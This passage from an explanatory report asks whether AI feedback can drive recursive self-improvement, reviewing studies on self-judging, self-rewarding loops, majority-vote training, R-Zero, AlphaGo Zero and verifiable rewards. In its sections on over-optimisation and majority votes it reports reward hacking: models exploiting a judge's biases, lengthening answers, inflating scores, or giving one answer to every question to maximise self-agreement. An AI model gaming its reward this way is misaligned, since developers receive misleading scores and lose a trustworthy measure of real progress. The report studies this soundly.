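| Trivia questions | 6.5%, −0.1 | 29.1%, +0.8 | 41.5%, +0.3 |

The gains in mathematics look small, partly because the larger models had less room to improve. Song and colleagues therefore also calculate a relative gap. For each question, they work out what share of the shortfall from a perfect score is removed by selection, then average over the questions. On the mathematics problems, the relative gap was 0.4 per cent for the smallest model and 20 per cent for the largest. With some judging methods, it rose steadily with the computing power used in pretraining.

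Sudoku is much easier for a computer program to check than to solve. The largest model nearly tripled its sudoku accuracy by selecting among its own answers, but the smaller ones gained nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had probably seen plenty of checking in mathematics during pretraining but little in sudoku. A particular model may be unable to check answers that are easy to check in theory.

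On trivia, selection had almost no effect at any size. This fits the original objection, since a model that has never learned a fact usually can't recognise it either.

Song and colleagues also paired each model with judges of other sizes. The gap widened with a stronger judge and narrowed with a stronger answering model, because the stronger model's remaining mistakes were harder to spot. If a model's answers improve but its judgement doesn't, its judgements will therefore become less and less useful to it.

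### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues explain self-training as "sharpening", in which the model learns to readily give the answers it already rates most highly. The rating can be a score the model gives as a judge or the probability it assigns to the complete answer.

A model may not give its own most probable answer, because it writes one word at a time. Suppose it begins an answer with "Yes" 60 per cent of the time and "No" 40 per cent. After "Yes" it gives each of two explanations half the time, so each of those complete answers has a probability of 30 per cent. After "No" it gives the same explanation 90 per cent of the time, so that complete answer has a probability of 36 per cent, which makes it the most probable. The model misses this answer if it picks the most probable word at each step, because it starts with "Yes". If it instead picks words at random according to their probabilities,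 it gives this answer only 36 per cent of the time.

The model can calculate the probability of any complete answer by multiplying the probabilities of its words. Finding the most probable answer is much harder, and may be practically impossible for long answers. Self-training can use this difference to improve the model.

Huang and colleagues analyse two ways of sharpening a model. In the first, the model writes many answers to each prompt and then learns to imitate the one with the highest rating. The second is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the same objective as in RLAIF, with the model's own rating as the reward. If the reward is the logarithm of an answer's probability and *w* is the size of the penalty, the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to

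*p*₀(*y*)^(1 + 1/*w*)

where *p*₀(*y*) is its starting probability. In the example, the "No" answer rises from 36 per cent to 42 per cent with *w* at 1, 55 per cent with *w* at 0.25 and 79 per cent with *w* at 0.1. Huang and colleagues prove that once an answer's probability passes a half, picking the likeliest word at each step is certain to produce it. Training doesn't have to go all the way to 100 per cent.

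They also tested the idea on seven models and six tasks. Taking the most probable of 50 complete answers often gave better results than picking the most likely word at each step. They then trained some of the models on answers selected this way, and these kept most of the improvement. A model trained this way can do in one attempt what previously took dozens, which saves a lot of computing power but requires no new knowledge.

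The number of samples that sharpening needs depends on how often the model already produces its best answer. If that answer has a probability of 1 in 100, the model needs about 100 attempts on average to produce it once. Huang and colleagues average this number over all the prompts and call it the coverage coefficient. If one prompt's best answer has a probability of 1 in 2 and another's has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the coefficient is the average of 2 and 1,000, which is 501, and almost all of it comes from the second prompt. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs more samples as this coefficient grows. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes do better, but only if the model has a structure that lets it generalise from what it finds.

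The theory defines success as giving the answer with the highest rating, whether or not that answer is right. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, a small Microsoft model's correct answers to mathematics problems tended to have higher probabilities than its incorrect ones, so sharpening could help. But if a model's highest-rated answer to a question is a popular misconception, sharpening will make the model give that answer more consistently.

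### Is judging really easier?

In *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that RLAIF works because judging is easier for models than writing. They asked three sizes of Google's FLAN-T5 to write a sentence about an everyday scene using words such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw". People checked the sentences, and the same models then judged, yes or no, whether each one used all the words correctly. For comparison, the last column below shows the score a judge would get by giving the same verdict every time.

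| Model size | Correct sentences | Correct verdicts | Best score from a constant verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 million parameters | 27% | 42% | 73% |
| 3 billion | 39% | 54% | 61% |
| 11 billion | 60% | 66% | 60% |

Every model scored higher at judging than at writing, but the two scores aren't comparable, because guessing gets half of all yes-or-no verdicts right and there are many ways to get a sentence wrong. The smallest model would have scored 73 per cent at judging by rejecting everything, and only the largest model did better than it would have by giving the same verdict every time.

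Even so, a judge that is right 42 per cent of the time may be useful. Selection works if the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, which can't be determined from overall accuracy alone. This judge might accept 95 per cent of the good sentences and 78 per cent of the bad ones, in which case selection would help a little.

Pang and colleagues' training results are better evidence. They used reinforcement learning to train the 780-million-parameter model on twelve reasoning tasks, with a frozen copy of the model judging whether each answer was correct. Average accuracy rose from 31.2 to 37.1 per cent. When they instead rewarded the model for matching the true answers, the average was 43.9 per cent. Training on the model's own judgements produced a little under half the improvement of training on the true answers, which is a lot for a model that small. On one task, which involves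 keeping track of five objects as people swap them, neither kind of training helped.

Other research is less encouraging. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work suggesting that models are often no better at choosing among their own answers than at producing a good one. It also cites evidence that models favour their own outputs. Song and colleagues saw a similar bias when they asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10. Every model gave 10 more often than any other score.

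How well a model can learn from its own judgement also depends on the difficulty of the problem. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments with puzzles in which the solver has to work out which people are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. A model with 4 billion parameters could use its own feedback to improve on puzzles with two or three people. Its feedback wasn't good enough for it to learn to solve puzzles with six to eight people, for which it needed the correct answers. Some smaller models changed correct solutions into incorrect ones. The paper notes that other researchers have improved models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may depend on the task or the family of models.

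### Recognising facts

Judging may be easier than answering even for trivia. In *The Future of Facts* (May 2026), Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. After each pass through the training data, they tested whether a model could state a fact and whether it could tell a true statement of it from a false one. The models consistently learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models also forgot how to state the old ones much faster than how to recognise them.

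A model can therefore check some facts that it can't recall, namely those it has seen only a few times. It can do neither for facts it has hardly ever seen, and both for very familiar ones. Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial models. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When given a score to check, it accepted 80 per cent of the true ones and rejected 88 per cent of the false ones.

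If GPT 5.4 judged its own guesses that well, selection would raise its accuracy from 50 to 87 per cent. That is probably too optimistic, because the researchers supplied the false scores. A model's own mistakes are answers it already found plausible, so they should be harder for it to reject. This may partly explain why Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia when models judged their own answers. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether self-training can exploit the gap they measured.

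They also found a problem that would affect any model judging its own knowledge. When they trained models on a changed fact, the models began to state the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. As a judge, such a model couldn't tell current from outdated information.

### A worked example

Arithmetic shows how a mediocre judge can produce a large improvement, and what stops the improvement. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 40 per cent of the time. A frozen copy of the model acts as judge, accepting 80 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones.

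Suppose 40 of every 100 answers a model gives to a question are right, and the judge accepts 32 of those 40 and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. Then 32 of the 50 accepted answers, or 64 per cent, are right. If the model learns to match the accepted answers exactly, its accuracy rises from 40 to 64 per cent, and the next round starts from there.

In general, if the model is right with probability *p* and the judge accepts right answers at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*, accuracy after one round is

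*p*′ = *ap* / (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*))

Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by *a*/*b*, which is about 2.7 here. If *a* equals *b*, the odds stay the same, which is Zenil and colleagues' result about imitation again. If *b* is larger than *a*, the model gets worse.

Suppose instead that, on a fixed fifth of the questions, the judge accepts 80 per cent of wrong answers and only 30 per cent of right ones.

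| Rounds completed | Same judge on every question | Judge prefers the wrong answer on a fifth of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 64% | 55% |
| 2 | 83% | 68% |
| 3 | 93% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 78% |
| Limit | 100% | 80% |

In the middle column, the judge makes many mistakes, but they are spread evenly over the questions, so training averages them out. Even a judge that accepts 55 per cent of right answers and 45 per cent of wrong ones would get the model to 90 per cent in 13 rounds. This may help explain why Lee and colleagues' model learned so well from a judge that was only slightly better than chance.

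In the last column, accuracy can't pass 80 per cent however many rounds the developers run. On the questions in the blind spot, the model starts right 40 per cent of the time and ends up almost always wrong. Song and colleagues observed something like this when a 72-billion-parameter model judged the answers of a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's answers became less varied, which they attribute to wrong answers that the judge had marked correct. Using the true answers to select the model's answers prevented this loss of variety.

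Even when the judge has no blind spot, the gains shrink from 24 points in the first round to about 4 in the fourth, because fewer wrong answers remain to remove. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) describes the same slowdown with a more general model, in which the gap between judging and solving ability drives improvement, so progress slows as the gap narrows.

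The example is too optimistic in assuming that the judge stays equally good as the answers improve, because better models make subtler mistakes. It is also too pessimistic, because it treats every question separately. A real model might learn something from the other questions that corrects its answers in the blind spot, though training with a judge that still rates the wrong answers higher would keep undoing the correction.

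### What RLAIF can add when the model judges itself

When a model acts as its own judge, RLAIF can train it to give good answers more reliably and with less computation, provided that it sometimes gives them already and usually rates them above its bad ones. This works particularly well for training behaviour. Pretraining data includes a lot of text about politeness, honesty and harm, so the model can often recognise a harmful answer that it would otherwise have given, and a written principle specifies what to look for. The same method can improve reasoning, as Pang and colleagues' experiment shows, when the model is better at checking its work than at getting it right the first time.

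Training a model on its own judgement can't supply facts that aren't in the training data, the prompts or the principles. It also can't remove a mistake that the model makes both when answering and when judging, unless training on other questions happens to correct it. The training can't reward an answer that the model never produces.

These limits matter a great deal for AI research. A model may be able to tell a sensible proposal for a new training method from a careless one, and RLAIF could then teach it to write more sensible proposals. But even if the result follows from the code and the data, finding out whether the method works usually requires running the experiment, which would be an outside check.

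Recursive self-improvement requires the judge to improve too. If the judge is frozen, every round trains the model towards the same standard, which limits the total gain. Developers can use the improved model as the next judge, but a model that gives better answers doesn't necessarily judge better. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that when a model was trained to solve problems, its ability to judge its own solutions did not improve correspondingly. Training it only to judge its solutions, however, made it about as good at solving problems as training it to solve them did. But rewarding accurate verdicts normally requires knowing which solutions are right, and a closed loop doesn't have that information.

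Pang and colleagues are more optimistic. They report that training a model on a larger set of questions, without supplying correct answers, improved both its answers and its judgements on new tasks. If a model's judgement can improve along with its answers, the next round of training has a better target than the last. Otherwise, the mistakes that remain are those the model is least able to recognise.

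## What happens when a model keeps training on its own feedback?

The model usually improves for a few rounds and then stops, and in some experiments it later gets worse. The early gains can be large, and in the best-known experiment the model also became slightly better at judging, which recursion requires. These results make it likely that RLAIF won't be recursive when a model judges itself, but they don't prove it, because the runs were short and mostly used small models.

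### A model that is its own judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tested a version of RLAIF in which each improved model becomes the judge for the next round. They used Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. People supplied the starting material, which was 3,200 good answers to requests and a set of ranked answers that the researchers turned into 1,630 examples of judging. Training on these examples produced the first model, M1. Each later round had four steps:

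1. A separate, fixed model writes new requests.
2. The current model writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model scores each answer out of five, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each request form a pair, and DPO trains the model to prefer the better one.

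Yuan and colleagues describe three iterations, but the first was the training on human examples. The model learned from its own judgement only twice.

| Model | What it learned from | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Human answers | – | 65.1% |
| M1 | Human answers and judging examples | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| M2 | M1's feedback | 15.4% | 80.4% |
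| M3 | M2's feedback | 20.4% | 81.7% |

When GPT-4 compared their responses directly, M2 beat M1 on 55.5 per cent of requests and lost on 11.7 per cent. M3 beat M2 on 47.7 per cent and lost on 12.5 per cent, so the second round also brought a large, though somewhat smaller, gain.

The judging results are less impressive. Training on the human examples raised the model's agreement with people by 13.6 points, while the two rounds of self-training added 1.7 and 1.3. With only 541 test examples, changes that small could be partly due to chance, although a measure of rank correlation also rose in both rounds. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model judged better because judging requires following instructions, and it was getting better at that in general.

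Some of the rise in win rates may come from longer answers, which judges tend to favour. The average answer more than doubled in length between M1 and M3. The model gained little in mathematics and logic, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 60.3 to 57.7 per cent. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

The process didn't rely entirely on the model's own feedback either. In each round, the researchers decided when to stop training by having Claude 2, an Anthropic model, compare saved versions of the model.

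### Training the judge as well

If a model's answers improve faster than its judgement, its feedback soon does little to improve them further. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to prevent this by giving the model a third role, the meta-judge, which compares the model's judgements and picks the more accurate one. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B and trained it on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. In each round the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 requests and judged every answer 11 times. The researchers then used DPO to train it on its preferred answers and, in the first two rounds, on its preferred judgements.

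The researchers also ran the older method on the same model. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo after an adjustment for length.

| Rounds completed | Judge not trained | Judge trained in rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

This comparison is probably the best evidence that RLAIF can be recursive for a while. With judge training, the model gained 4 points in the fourth round, compared with only 0.6 without it, and its progress did not clearly slow over the four rounds. On a harder set of requests the final scores were closer, at 27.3 per cent without judge training and 29.1 per cent with it, each with a margin of error of about two points.

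However, the judge developed serious biases. When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the one with the higher score 63 per cent of the time in the first round and 98 per cent in the second. The judge learned to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from very good ones. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* partly attributes the third round's limited improvement to the meta-judge's other main bias, which favoured whichever judgement came first.

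It is also unclear how much the judge improved. Its agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the increase didn't last. In one comparison with GPT-4's verdicts, the two methods ended with almost the same agreement, 64.4 and 64.5 per cent. In another, agreement was 57.4 per cent with judge training and 53.0 per cent without it, but that test had only 170 pairs of answers. Adding a meta-judge seems to have delayed the stall, but the meta-judge was the same model, and its judgements weren't checked against any outside standard.

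### Saturation

Song and colleagues measured the stall directly by repeating their cycle of answering, judging and training on school mathematics problems, using four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The generation-verification gap, the improvement a model can get by selecting among its own answers, fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for every model size. When a model simply labelled its answers as correct or incorrect, without reasoning first, the gap nearly disappeared after one round.

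A gap of zero means that the answers the judge selects are no better than the rest, so the model would learn nothing useful from further training on them. A change in test score is harder to interpret because it can have many causes.

### Majority votes

A model can also provide its own feedback without a judge reading and scoring its answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 32 answers to each mathematics problem. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common final answer and 0 if it didn't. This is still a closed loop, because the only evidence that an answer is right is that the model often gives it.

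The method worked well at first, roughly doubling the model's accuracy at its peak on competition problems that weren't in the training set. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well at its peak as training on the true answers.

On the third set, which had 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. It kept improving slowly when the model trained on the true answers instead. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the other sets when the researchers trained for longer. By then the model was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question.

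A model that answers "7" to every question always agrees with itself, so it earns the highest possible reward. Shafayat and colleagues note that developers can avoid this collapse by stopping training in time, but they recommend using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop, which is an outside check.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports the same early success and later collapse for other rewards that come from the model itself, though different methods fail in different ways. It also finds that training on small datasets prevents the collapse, and that even incorrect majority votes can improve a model's reasoning. So an early gain doesn't show that the model's verdicts were right, and some of the gain may come from practice at reasoning.

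### Models that set their own questions

A fixed list of questions could itself cause a stall, since a model eventually learns what it can from them. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed that limit by making two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question 10 times, and the Challenger's basic reward is

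reward = 1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|

where *p* is the share of answers that match the most common one. If five of the ten match, the reward is 1. If eight match, it is 0.4, and if all ten do, it is 0. The Challenger therefore learns to write questions on which the Solver is divided, and loses reward for repeating itself. The Solver then trains on the questions for which between three and seven answers matched, treating the most common answer as correct.

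The table shows average scores on mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen3. Fifteen steps of Solver training make up one round.

| Solver training steps | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 |
| 15 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 48.1 |
| 30 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 |
| 45 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 |
| 60 | 25.2 | 38.3 | 46.5 |

All three models ended well above where they started, but nearly all the improvement came in the first round. Even the largest model made 84 per cent of its total gain by step 15. Huang, Yu and colleagues conclude that using a larger model delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. That trend is based on only three models, and the mid-sized model's scores at steps 15 and 30 differ by a hundredth of a point.

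The Challenger's reward helps to explain the decline. It favours questions on which the Solver's answers disagree, and a majority vote is least reliable on those questions. VentureBeat reported that 79 per cent of the majority answers were right in the first round and that the figure fell as the Challenger wrote harder questions.

### Errors that the model and judge share

A model that judges its own answers usually can't correct mistakes that it also makes when judging. This explains why its improvement would stall, but not why it would get worse overall.

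Using the improved model as the next judge helps only if it makes fewer of those errors when judging, and it may even strengthen them. A model that scores long answers slightly higher trains itself to write longer ones, and nothing in the loop corrects the bias. The meta-judge's growing bias towards high scores developed in much the same way.

A different judge could break the pattern if it makes different mistakes. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) modifies R-Zero by using several variants of the Solver and rewarding questions on which their majority answers disagree. This can expose an error that only some of the variants make, but not one that they all make, because then their answers agree.

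### Over-optimising an imperfect judge

Reward hacking can make a model worse, because the longer training continues, the more it can exploit the judge's biases. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2022. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human preferences and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then trained a language model to please the small ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fitted the results:

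true improvement = *d* × (α − β × ln *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, so it measures how far training has moved the model. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes how useful its scores are at first, and β describes how quickly they become misleading.

If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the true improvement is 1.0 when *d* is 1. It peaks at about 1.8 when *d* is 4.5, falls to 1.3 when *d* is 8 and reaches zero when *d* is 12.2. In general, the peak comes at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1), and the improvement reaches zero when the model is about 2.7 times as far from its starting point as it was at the peak. Larger reward models gave higher peaks, but the true improvement still fell afterward.

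Splitting training into many short rounds doesn't make a frozen judge more accurate, and together the rounds can move the model as far from its starting point as one long run. The formula doesn't directly cover a judge that changes each round. Still, Shafayat and colleagues saw the same warning sign, a sharp rise in KL divergence, in their majority-vote experiment, where the judgement did change with the model. The rise came just as accuracy collapsed and the model's reward jumped.

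### Loss of diversity

Repeated training can also make a model's outputs less varied. The extreme case is model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on text written by the previous one. The models got steadily worse at predicting real text, and rare material tended to disappear first.

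Sampling alone can make rare facts disappear. If a fact appears in one of every 10,000 examples that a model writes, and its successor learns from 10,000 of them, there is a 37 per cent chance that none contains the fact. Once a generation has lost the fact completely, later generations have nowhere to learn it from.

But Shumailov and colleagues replaced the data in each round of their main experiments. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year that the result changes if developers keep the original data and add each new batch to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so after 100 rounds it is 100 times as large as after the first. When the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its value after the first round. Experiments with language models and image generators also showed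 no collapse when the data accumulated.

Developers have little reason to throw away their human-written text, so it is more realistic to assume that they add model-generated text to it than that they replace it. Model collapse is therefore a poor argument that self-training must make models worse. But keeping the old data only prevents a decline, and recursive self-improvement needs continued gains.

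Selection by a judge, which neither of these studies used, reduces variety in another way. Song and colleagues tracked how often at least one of several answers to a question was right. Over successive rounds, this rate rose when the model had only a few attempts and fell when it had many. They suggest that the judge may have rejected rare correct answers, leading the model to settle on wrong ones.

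For example, a model that gives the right answer to a hard question 10 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of giving it at least once in 32 attempts. If training cuts the rate to 1 per cent, the chance falls to 28 per cent. A model might become more accurate on easy questions while losing its occasional correct answers to hard ones, and later rounds of training would need those answers.

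### Attempts to keep the loop going

Several later projects try to get more improvement from such loops, mostly by changing R-Zero. Some bring in outside information. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) trains its Solver for 100 steps, more than twice as many as the best R-Zero run in the table, but people provide some supervision. *Agent0* (2025) reports improvements of 18 per cent in mathematics and 24 per cent in general reasoning without outside training data, but it gives its models tools, whose results don't depend on the model's own judgement.

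Other projects still depend on the model's own judgements. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) no longer trains a separate Challenger, but it combines the Solver's answers to decide which are correct. *J-Zero* (2026) starts without data and develops a judge alongside the Challenger and Solver. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge each step of its reasoning, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics. These changes may make the judgements more accurate, but they don't add a way to detect errors in them.

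There is also a mathematical guarantee for self-rewarding training. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a simplified version in which the model's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that the risk of failure after *T* rounds is at most

(1 / (γδ√*n*)) × [1/√*c* + √κ₀ / (1 + √(*nc*))^((*T*−1)/2)]

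Here, the model fails on a prompt if its most probable answer, or top answer, has a probability of 1 − δ or less. Each round uses *n* examples, and *c* is the lowest probability of the model's top answer on any prompt in any round. γ is the margin between the top answer and the runner-up. κ₀ is the starting model's "policy condition number", the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of its top answer, so it is large when those probabilities are low.

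The second term in the square brackets shrinks quickly. If *n* is 10,000 and *c* is 0.01, each extra round divides it by about 3.3, so a poor start soon stops mattering. The first term doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so only more examples per round can reduce the remaining risk. Fu and colleagues note that experiments show a similar pattern of fast early gains followed by a plateau.

The guarantee relies on no outside information, and it concerns the model's confidence rather than its accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and one wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With this reward and a KL penalty of 1, each ideal round squares the odds, so the model is right 31 per cent of the time after one round, 16 per cent after two and 4 per cent after three. This meets the theorem's standard for success, because the model has become very sure of its most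 likely answer. Self-rewarding improves accuracy only when that answer is usually right to begin with.

### What would overturn the method claim

Refuting the claim that RLAIF won't be recursive when a model judges itself would take a long training run in which the current model is always the judge. The run could not use new human labels, stronger models or program checks, even to decide when to stop. Separate tests, scored by people or against known answers, would then have to show that both the model's answers and its judgement had kept improving.

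Rising scores alone wouldn't be enough, because a model can improve for many rounds while approaching a fixed limit. A better test would be to train several copies of the original model on the same budget, each with a judge from a different round. If the judge from round 10 produced a better model than the original judge did, and the judge from round 20 a better one still, the gains would be helping to produce further gains. The fourth round of training in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* suggests that this can happen briefly. A similar result after 20 rounds would be strong evidence against the method claim.

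A run that improved steadily for dozens of rounds, with no sign that later judges were more useful, would be weaker evidence of recursive self-improvement. It would cast doubt on the experiments that found saturation, but it would not show that the improvement was recursive.

### From small models to the frontier

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest had 72 billion. The most capable models of 2026 are much better at reasoning and at checking their work. Whether the results apply to them depends on the cause of the stall.

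The problem with majority votes should apply to models of any size. Any model can maximise the reward by giving the same answer to every question, though a developer might stop training long before a large model found that solution. Shared errors should persist too, because a better model makes fewer mistakes but is still likely to miss some of them when it judges itself. Song and colleagues found that models from 7 to 72 billion parameters saturated at about the same rate, which is the most direct evidence that size doesn't solve the problem.

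Larger models, however, can remove a greater share of their errors by selecting among their own answers, and the largest R-Zero model kept improving for longest. A frontier model might therefore gain more before it stalls, perhaps including skills useful for AI research. The failure of small models as judges doesn't rule this out, since the 72-billion-parameter model could check sudoku even though the small ones couldn't. Companies may also have run such loops on their best models without publishing the results.

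## Does a check from outside the model keep improvement going?

An outside check can keep a system improving long after its own judgement would have stopped helping. With such a check, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play at Go without learning from human games. Similar checks have made language models much better at mathematics and programming, though researchers disagree about whether the models gain new abilities or become more reliable at what they could already do. The improvement is also limited to what the check can measure, and much of AI research has no quick and easy check.

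In the earlier worked example, the judge's blind spot held accuracy at 80 per cent. A perfect check accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, so training can in principle take the model to 100 per cent on any question that it sometimes gets right. The model can write all its own examples, because the information about which ones succeeded comes from outside.

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's earlier Go programs began by learning from thousands of games between people. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described a version that started from random play. It had one neural network, which gave a probability for each possible move and a prediction of who would win. Training repeated the following loop:

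1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, a search looks ahead through many possible continuations, using the network to suggest moves and evaluate positions.
2. Because it looks ahead, the search usually finds better moves than the network's first suggestions.
3. When the game ends, the rules of Go determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the actual winner.
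5. The updated network goes back into the search, which now plays better, and the loop starts again.

Apart from a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large, training minimises

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*m*) × ln *p*(*m*)

Here *z* is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and *v* is the network's prediction of *z*. For each move *m*, *π*(*m*) is the weight that the search gave it and *p*(*m*) is the network's own probability. The second part trains the network to predict, without searching, the weights that the search found by looking ahead. The first part, the squared error between *z* and *v*, is the outside check. If the network predicts 0.9 for a position and then loses, the error is 3.61, compared with 0.01 for a win. A network that overrates a type of position will keep losing from it, and training will correct the mistake however confident the network was.

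After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It matched a stronger version, AlphaGo Master, after 21 days and surpassed it by day 40. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), the paper on the project, stresses that the program had no human knowledge beyond the rules.

A better network made the search stronger, and the stronger search produced better games for the network to learn from, so each improvement in the network helped produce the next. Within Go, this fits the definition of recursive self-improvement, although people designed the search, the network's architecture and the learning algorithm, and those designs didn't change. It also shows that a system can improve by training only on data it has generated.

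AlphaGo Zero's gains still got smaller. By the ratings that Silver and Hassabis give, it gained roughly 1,100 points between days 3 and 21, rising from the level of the version that beat Lee (about 3,700) to that of Master (about 4,800). Over the next 19 days it gained only a few hundred more, finishing somewhat above 5,000.

Go is also unusually well suited to this kind of training. Every game ends in a clear result that takes almost no computation to check, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the player.

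### Verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies the same principle to language models. A program compares the model's final answer to a math problem with the known answer, or runs tests on the model's code. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes RLVR as the standard way to train models to write long chains of reasoning, but notes that it works only for tasks with a reliable check, such as math and competitive programming.

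In a common version, the model writes several answers to each problem, and each answer's effect on training depends on how it compares with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58, so training makes the right ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, they all get the same score, and the model learns nothing from them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum to address this, introducing problems in an order that suits the model's progress.

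People normally supply both the problems and the answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had the model write its own problems instead, with the programming language Python as the check. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs them to find the output. The model then has to solve one of three kinds of problem:

- Deduction: predict the output from the program and the input.
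- Abduction: find an input that makes the program give a particular output.
- Induction: write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs, including some that the model has not seen.

When the model writes a problem that it can solve only some of the time, it receives a reward of 1 minus its success rate, so a problem it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875. It receives no reward for a problem that it always or never solves.

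R-Zero's model also wrote its own questions, but its majority answers became less reliable as the questions got harder. Absolute Zero avoids this problem because it gets its answers by running Python, which is as reliable on hard problems as on easy ones.

Zhao and colleagues trained several models this way, starting from a single program that returns its input. They then tested the models on standard programming and mathematics questions written by people.

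| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |

After training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen coder averaged 50.4 overall, ahead of similar models trained on thousands of human-written problems. Larger Qwen models gained more. On tasks like those in training, the two larger models kept improving after the smallest had levelled off.

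Some of the gain probably came from knowledge the models already had. Scores rose much more in mathematics than in programming, although all the training problems were about programs. The largest coder model also started with a lower mathematics score than the mid-sized one. After Zhao and colleagues trained the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 46.8, almost the same as the 46.7 that Alibaba's instruction-trained version scored on the same tests.

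In Absolute Zero, the same model writes the problems and solves them, so as it improves it could in theory write itself better problems. But training the model to write problems, and not just solve them, raised its final average score by only 1.4 points. That comparison probably understates the effect of better problems, because the current model wrote the problems in both cases and may have improved at writing them even when trained only to solve them. A cleaner test would have the finished model write problems for a fresh copy of the starting model.

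### New abilities or better odds?

If RLVR only makes a model more likely to give answers that it could already give, the starting model sets a ceiling, and the training can't continue indefinitely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current RLVR does have this ceiling. They gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

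pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

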